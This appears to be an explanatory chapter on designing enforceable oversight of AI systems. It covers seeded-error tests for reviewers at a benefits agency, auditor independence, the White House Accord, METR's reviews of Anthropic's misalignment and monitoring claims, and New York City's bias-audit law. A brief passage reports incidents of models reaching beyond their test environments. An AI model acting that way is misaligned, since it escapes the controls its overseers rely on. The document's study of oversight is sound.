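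A new version of the AI may make different errors that reviewers have not learned to recognise. But if every small update required a new test, the supplier might put off useful fixes. The agency keeps copies of the data behind past flags, so it could run 1,000 past claims through both versions and retest its reviewers only if more than 2% of the results changed. The 2% threshold is a judgement, but two people checking whether an update exceeded it would get the same answer.

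Better AI can also make oversight worse. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it. If the agency's AI improved until only 1% of flags were wrong, each reviewer would see two or three a month. Regular seeded errors would keep reviewers in practice at spotting errors.

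### Staff who know about the test

People usually take more care when they know someone is watching, so an announced test week would only show the agency how staff behave during that week. If the agency tested staff in secret, they would probably find out eventually and resent it. The drafter's solution is to tell staff that seeding goes on all year, but not which flags are seeded. Any extra care they take then lasts all year and benefits real claimants.

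Seeding makes errors more common, so reviewers may still catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would in ordinary work. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when 1% did. At the agency, 46 seeded errors among a reviewer's 750 flags a quarter would raise the share of wrong flags from 5% to about 10%.

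Staff may also learn to recognise the invented claims, for example because their case numbers look unusual. The agency can check for both problems by comparing how often reviewers catch the seeded errors with how often they catch the roughly 30 real ones in each quarterly sample. If reviewers caught 95% of the seeded errors but only 18 of the 30 real ones (60%), the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. The agency should then make the seeded errors harder to recognise, and rely on the lower catch rate in the meantime.

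### Errors nobody thought to seed

A tester can seed only errors that someone has already imagined or found. The monthly sample of real flags partly makes up for this, and because two caseworkers examine it independently, the agency can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 24 wrong flags and the other finds 25, of which 20 are the same. The first caseworker found 20 of the second's 25, or 80%. If the first found 80% of all the wrong flags in the sample, the total is about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30. Together they found 29, so they probably missed one.

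This estimate will be too low if the caseworkers miss the same errors. For example, if an employer reported the wrong income and both caseworkers trusted the record, neither would find the mistake. The agency needs evidence from outside its own files, such as successful appeals, complaints and calls to a few of the claimants in the sample. Whenever one of these reveals a new type of error, the tester should add it to the next set of seeded flags.

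Some faults show up only across many cases. The AI could flag one nationality far more often than others even if every flag were correct, and a reviewer checking one file at a time would find nothing to reject. Gaube and colleagues assign such problems to "systemic oversight", in which people monitor results across many decisions and can have the system redesigned or retrained. The agency should test this by planting such a pattern in invented monthly figures and seeing whether the people who monitor them notice.

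### The benefits agency's test clause

The drafter adds the following to the agency's requirement:

> Each quarter, someone outside the review team must plant 46 wrong flags among each reviewer's ordinary work, using invented claimants. These flags must include every type of error the agency has discovered in the past year. Reviewers must know that this happens, but not which flags are planted. To pass, a reviewer must reject at least 45 of the 46 planted flags before a payment would stop, and record a reason that identifies the error in each. They must also have rejected no more than 5% of the correct flags they handled in the quarterly sample. If a reviewer failed their latest test or has not yet taken one, their decision may stop a payment only if a reviewer who has passed also confirms the flag. If a new version of the AI changes more than 2% of the results for a fixed set of 1,000 past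 claims, the agency may not use it to stop payments until all reviewers have taken a new test on its flags. The agency may not discipline reviewers for failing a test.

The agency can adopt this clause without a change in the law, because it covers only the agency's own staff and how they work. However, the agency needs to run each new version on past claims before it goes live, so the supply contract should require the supplier to allow this.

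If the four reviewers kept working as they do now, each would miss all 46 seeded errors. Nobody would then be qualified to confirm a colleague's decision, so no flag could stop a payment until at least one reviewer passed the test.

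## Choosing who judges compliance

Almost everyone who checks the benefits agency's work is on its payroll, including the caseworkers who decide which flags in the quarterly sample were wrong. Suppose the sample contains 30 wrong flags and reviewers caught 20 of them. The agency scores 67% and fails its 80% standard. But if the caseworkers judged five of the ten missed flags to be correct, the score would be 20 out of 25, or 80%, and the agency would pass. Five generous verdicts among 600 are hard to notice, and the caseworkers may not realise they are being generous.

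### Four kinds of judge

An organisation can assess itself, hire an auditor, accept an auditor someone else chooses, or answer to a public inspector. The table's entries are judgements based on how each arrangement works, not measurements.

| Judge | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | None | Complete | Knows the system well, but may know little about auditing | Low |
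| An auditor the organisation chooses and pays | Weak if the auditor wants repeat business | Whatever the organisation agrees to | The organisation can pick an expert or a soft touch | Medium, though competition on price may cut the work short |
| An auditor someone else chooses | Stronger, if the fee does not depend on the verdict | Needs a contract or a law | Depends on who is available | Medium, plus the cost of running the selection |
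| A public inspector | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Strong if the law compels it | Hard to recruit on public pay | High, for taxpayers or through a levy |

Self-assessment is common in AI law. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a system that evaluates benefit claims assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market. The provider understands the system better than any outsider, but also has the most to lose if the system fails the assessment.

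An outside auditor has less at stake, but one who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues examined this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

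The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose the auditor. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to recheck than an opinion about whether an AI is safe. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors from the same profession can give different answers when they work under different terms.

A public inspector has an advantage only if it has legal powers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the US government vet the most advanced AI for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged him to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors hold every company to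 the same standard.

### What to settle about the judge

Whichever judge a drafter picks, the requirement has to specify the judge's qualifications, how conflicts of interest are handled, the standard the judge applies, the judge's duty to publish, and what happens after an adverse finding.

The qualifications an assessor needs depend on the question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine an organisation's controls and evidence. Neither background is enough for every question. For example, an expert in testing AI could easily misjudge whether a claimant was entitled to housing benefit.

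*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, gives a short starting list of conflict-of-interest rules for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that the companies neither own nor govern these evaluators and have no other significant business with them. It also asks evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

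Such lists are hard to make complete. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's longer standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of a company offering its evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may soften a report so that the company invites them back. A ban on taking jobs for a fixed period would address the problem of job offers, but evaluators would still have a reason to soften reports as long as the company decides whom to invite back.

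Setting the standard is sometimes the hardest part. An auditor can count rejected flags, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about this that an auditor could verify. On such a question an auditor can offer only an informed opinion, so a requirement should ask for that opinion, the evidence behind it and the auditor's confidence. A bare "pass" would suggest false precision.

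The rules for publishing an audit report should cover whether it is released, who may cut passages and for what reasons, and whether readers are told about the cuts. An adverse finding, like a complaint, should trigger a deadline for a named person or body to correct the problem. Otherwise the organisation can acknowledge the finding and change nothing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

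1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

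The mention of hacking came shortly after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

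Here is how these terms compare with the four elements of an enforceable requirement:

| Element | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Corrector | The internal team checks that problems get fixed, and the board committee ensures it | Who makes the repair, and who can halt training or delay a release |
| Evidence | The board committee receives the auditors' reports | What the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company may read the result |
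| Deadline | Dates for the team, the auditor, the roadmap and the standards | When the auditor must finish, and how quickly the company must fix a fault |
| Sanction | None | What happens to a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor |

The Accord does best on the corrector, since a board committee normally has real power over a company. The December dates are testable in a limited sense, because on New Year's Day two checkers with access to the contracts could agree on whether all six companies had hired somebody. But a company could meet the January date with very low standards, because it sets its own.

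The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor might break US consumer law on deceptive statements, but that law would punish only the false claim, not a weak audit.

### The auditors' criticism and the case for voluntary terms

Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies, criticises the Accord for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before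 work begins, and independent reviews of assessors' work.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) is open about a similar interest, arguing that rules would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Accreditation rules would probably bring such firms more work, and might exclude research groups that know more about advanced AI but have no auditing licence. That is a reason for caution about adopting such rules, but it hardly affects the diagnosis, because anyone can check whether a two-page document defines "independent".

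There is still a reasonable case for starting with voluntary terms. They take effect quickly, with the Accord's first deadlines falling three months after the signing, whereas the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. A law might also lock in the wrong test. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Companies that try different auditors now could show lawmakers what works. The Accord allows for this, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

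This argument supports voluntary terms but does not justify vague ones. The six companies could have promised, without new laws, to publish their audits or to refuse any auditor who had helped build their controls. Lawmakers will also learn little from the experiment if the results go only to board committees.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic had outsiders reviewing its work before the Accord. The company also assesses itself in reports on the risks from its own models. One part of its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

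On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The public could read only a redacted version, which omitted examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

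The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A "pass or fail" audit would not have shown that they accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. This matters because, if the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the verdict may not hold for the next model.

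Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after the company commented. But a veto makes every published review harder to interpret, even if nobody uses it, because readers can't tell whether other reviews were blocked. A company could commission ten reviews, block the three most critical, and let the public see only the other seven.

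The terms have since changed. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The first, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

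Better access for the judge therefore left the public with less of the evidence. The October reviewers saw one document and could publish their whole review of it, whereas readers have to take more on trust from the November team, which saw far more. This may be worth accepting, since a well-informed judge is more likely to be right, but it makes the judge's independence more important. Better access does not always leave the public with less evidence. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions it pointed out, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

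METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) issued an updated review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold has little force if the company can keep disagreeing with its evaluator about whether its models have crossed it.

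Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have a regulator's powers.

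The objection about authority is the stronger one. Few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them know each other, so applying accountants' rules strictly might leave nobody qualified to do the work. METR's critical findings also suggest that social ties have not stopped it from speaking openly. But speaking openly does not give an evaluator the power to make a company act.

### Competing proposals in the United States

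Lawmakers and companies have proposed several ways to organise this. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes five broad forms:

- independent audits of particular uses of AI;
- a market of "independent verification organisations" that certify models against specific claims or requirements;
- a single independent or semi-independent testing body;
- a government body that assesses and approves systems before release;
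- evaluators embedded in the companies, like METR at Anthropic.

These four arrangements differ most in who chooses the judge and what happens after a bad result. Verification organisations that compete for customers may face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors to please the companies they judge, unless somebody else assigns them. A single testing body prevents companies from choosing a lenient judge, but there is no second opinion when it makes a mistake. Government approval is the only form with a built-in sanction, since a system that fails cannot go on sale. It is also the slowest to set up and the most exposed to political pressure. Embedded evaluators may get the best access, but only while the company wants them there.

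CDT warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites as one example New York City's law on hiring tools, which may have been too narrow to change what employers do.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Federal rules could displace existing state ones. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Congress would have to weigh a new right to inspect models against the possible loss of duties that California and New York already impose, such as deadlines for reporting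 incidents.

### An auditor for the benefits agency

The drafter decides not to let the agency choose its own auditor, because of the problem Gujarat illustrates. The ombudsman can already inspect the agency's records, but has too few staff to re-examine flags every quarter. The drafter therefore has the national audit office choose an auditor and set the fee, which the agency pays.

The auditor does not need to repeat all the caseworkers' work. If the caseworkers wrongly accepted five flags that staff should have rejected, those five would be among about 550 that both groups had accepted. An auditor who re-examined 100 of the 550 at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the caseworkers did this every quarter, the chance of finding at least one within a year would be 98%. Caseworkers could also improve the score by calling a correct flag wrong when staff had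 rejected it, so the auditor also re-examines every rejection, about 50 flags. At an hour per flag, the whole check takes about 150 hours a quarter.

> The national audit office must choose an auditor every three years and set a fee that does not depend on the findings. The agency may not dismiss the auditor. Everyone who re-examines flags for the auditor must have at least two years' experience of deciding benefit claims. Nobody on the audit may have worked for the agency or the supplier in the previous three years, or accept work from either for two years afterwards. Each quarter, the auditor must re-examine every flag in the sample that staff rejected. It must also re-examine 100 flags drawn at random from those in the sample that staff confirmed and the caseworkers judged correct. If it finds that any of the 100 is wrong, it must re-examine the rest of the group they were drawn from.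 The auditor must apply the definitions in this policy, and its verdicts replace the caseworkers'. It may read every record, and must publish its report within 30 days of receiving the caseworkers' results. The agency may remove only personal data from the report, and may publish a reply. If the auditor's verdicts turn a pass into a failure, the Head of Claims Review has 15 days from the report to publish the measures chosen to meet the standard.

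The requirement of two years' experience is a compromise, because the people who know benefit claims best have usually worked for the agency. Former staff can join the audit three years after leaving the agency, and caseworkers from other public bodies can join immediately.

The full recheck will sometimes be unnecessary. Honest caseworkers may still miss about one wrong flag a quarter, and the auditor's sample of 100 would include it roughly once every five or six quarters. The agency would then pay for about 450 more reviews and probably find nothing else wrong.

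The audit office may need a new legal power to appoint the auditor. Until parliament grants it, the agency could ask the office to choose the auditor informally, and the agency could promise to follow the rest of the clause. That promise would be no more binding than the Accord, but anyone could check whether the agency had kept it.

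## What happened when New York City required bias audits

New York City requires some employers to have an independent auditor check their AI for bias. The requirement, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It specifies a metric, a notice period and daily fines, and it requires employers to publish the results. It is far more precise than a policy of "appropriate human oversight", yet few employers have published an audit, and nobody can tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

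### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs or promotions and has enough influence on the decision. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* describes three duties for an employer that uses one:

- An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year.
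- The employer must publish a summary of the results.
- It must notify candidates at least 10 business days before it uses the tool.

The department enforces these duties with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. But *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not define whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If each applicant counted as a violation, an employer with 1,000 applicants could owe 1,000 times as much.

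Candidates who receive the notice can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability. If the employer refuses, candidates can either accept the tool or not apply.

### The impact ratio

The law's metric compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor divides this by the highest group's rate:

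> impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Auditors calculate this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

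US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, so they are not below that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "four-fifths rule" a rule of thumb, and it does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or set any other passing threshold. If a tool selected 50% of men and 20% of women, the employer could publish the ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. Separate laws ban discrimination, and other agencies enforce them.

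The law also doesn't specify what an auditor should examine. Cen and Alur note that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or only part of it. Suppose a tool recommends equal shares of men and women, and a recruiter then rejects most of the women. An audit of the tool alone would show a perfect ratio. If readers take that ratio to measure fair hiring, the audit has a construct validity problem.

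### Missing data

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were. If 20 more people in the example had applied without stating their sex, the published ratio for women would still be 0.8, but the true ratio would depend on their sex and which of them the tool selected.

| The 20 unrecorded applicants | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
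|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the law allows | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 120 (33%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 60 of 120 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| All men, none selected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 120 (42%) | 0.96 |
| All men, all selected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 120 (58%) | 0.69 |

Sex is unrecorded for only 9% of the applicants, yet these 20 people could move the ratio from a clear breach of the four-fifths rule to perfect equality. Auditors could narrow the range because they know how many of the 20 the tool selected, even without knowing their sex. Local Law 144 does not make auditors publish this number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require it.

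Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. They calculated that 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unrecorded applicants belonged to the group in question, though they accept that this is unlikely to be true of every group. If the unrecorded applicants instead resembled the recorded ones, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, which is still enough to make many of the published results unreliable.

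Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical reason is that selection rates are unstable in small groups. In a group of five applicants, selecting one more person raises the rate by 20 percentage points. But Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups, so the audits provide the least information about some of the people with the most reason to worry about discrimination.

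### Scores and cut-offs

Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this test can miss serious bias because it compares the groups at only one point in the range of scores.

In one of their constructed examples, two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores cluster around the average while the other's are spread widely. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14 points, the result depends entirely on the employer's cut-off:

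| Cut-off | Clustered group selected | Spread-out group selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 points (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 points | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

An employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 60 points would select almost five times as large a share of the group with more spread-out scores as of the other group, but its published audit would show no difference between the two. A cutoff of 40 points would favour the other group.

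This also happens with real data, though less dramatically. Filippi and colleagues used data on 77,460 candidates to test each of a recruitment company's 10 scoring models for bias by sex and by ethnicity. In three of these 20 tests, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's actual cut-off (50 on a scale of 0 to 100) but not at the median. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the actual cut-off.

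The simplest remedy is to use the employer's own cut-off. If there is none, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but anyone can check their arithmetic.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool used for one kind of job, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications. The law does not cover all such software, so nobody knows how many of them should have published an audit.

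About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues, who collected 13 different reports in the law's first months, found only nine low ratios out of 386. Part of the difference is that the 53% counts audits rather than individual ratios, and an audit that can contain dozens of ratios is included if even one is low.

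In 16% of the reports, the audits used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores did not measure how the tool treats people. Another auditor's test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Employers can also pool their data with other employers that use the same tool. Suppose nine employers each select 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, while a tenth selects 50 of 100 men and only 25 of 100 women. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5. Together, the ten employers select 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so all ten could publish a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much data from the employer itself an audit contained.

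Because the law doesn't set a passing value, some auditors decided for themselves whether a tool passed. BABL AI, the firm behind the "criterion audit", said tools had "passed" its standards even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. This may be because the tools were good, the standards were lenient, or employers did not publish the failures.

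Even the yearly deadline was hard to check. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and 86% of the audits did not give the date when the employer first used the tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to help employers comply with the law, also list unreliable data among its problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

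### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

An employer can avoid all these difficulties by concluding that the law does not apply. Under the department's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

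Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and an interview and a CV 30% each. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Only the first has to publish an audit, and an applicant cannot tell which employer is which.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for bias audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers then wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

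These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply, or might send notices by email, where the students could not see them. It might also be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is complying.

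Some evidence suggests that employers have hidden audits. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then did not publish the audit. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a reason to hide a low ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine does little to deter an employer that expects nobody to notice the missing audit.

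Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that turns information about applicants into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. This would make some employers pay to audit tools they hardly use and remove an incentive to rely less on AI. But it would let two checkers agree on whether the law applies without reconstructing how each employer makes decisions.

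The law imposes no duties on the companies that build these tools, mainly because many are outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer may therefore have to commission an audit that needs data only the tool's supplier holds.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law up to June 2025. It found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

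The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had published the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law. The 17 is a count of potential problems, so it does not show how many employers broke the law.

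The department found one problem in documents where another checker found 17 potential problems. Poor checking probably explains much of this gap, so it doesn't prove that the requirement is untestable. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to poor checking, because the department refused to investigate all 17 potential problems.

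The 32 companies came from Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits, so neither review could find an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

For those employers, the department relied mostly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, about AI hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The online instructions also did not explain how to complain about such a tool.

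Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of the department, told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). This is weak evidence that employers were complying, since most test calls were misrouted and applicants rarely know whether the law covers a tool. Mayuga also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach".

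Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to start its own investigations, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a way to find violations without complaints, arguing that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

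### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

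There has been little visible enforcement of Local Law 144 so far. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement as "quiet" in August, and the city does not appear to have announced any fines under the law by late November. The city council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

Connecticut and Illinois have chosen different approaches. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that borrows from New York City's but replaces the bias audit with more detailed notices. Unlike New York City, which sets no limit on the bias an audit finds, Illinois has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It does not require them to audit their tools or otherwise measure bias.

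### The law's four elements

Local Law 144 has all four elements of an enforceable requirement when an audit or notice is missing, but hardly any when an audit finds bias.

| Element | If an audit or notice is missing | If the tool is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Corrector | The employer | Nobody |
| Evidence | The employer's website, but no proof of whether the law applies | The impact ratios, which may be incomplete |
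| Deadline | An audit every year; notice 10 business days before use | None |
| Sanction | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | None under this law |

The metric allows an audit to report equality at the median score even when there is none at the cut-off an employer uses. It also has no passing value, so even an accurate ratio of 0.4 does not oblige anyone to act. Because of the law's scope, the absence of a published audit does not show whether an employer complied. Missing data, pooling, random test scores and the removal of old audits when new ones come out all weaken the evidence. The enforcer was responsible for the misrouted complaints and probably for much of the gap between the two reviews of the 32 companies.

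The law's scope was probably its most damaging flaw. A better metric would improve only the audits that employers choose to publish, and even if the department enforced the law more actively, it would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives a score before it could fine anyone. The city could cheaply fill much of the gap in evidence by requiring employers to send every audit to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

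### The case for the law

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it produced public data where there had been almost none. Anyone can now download and reanalyse the results of 116 audits. Nearly everything researchers know about the law's weaknesses, including the random test scores and the missing data, comes from documents that employers published because of it.

The law may also have changed how some employers behave. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law.

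It is unclear whether the law has made hiring fairer. An employer that drops its AI goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased, and the law does not require any figures about those recruiters. The published audits are unlikely to be typical if employers hide bad results. They can show that some tools have low ratios, but not how common such tools are or whether discrimination has fallen.

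### The benefits agency's clause on scope and groups

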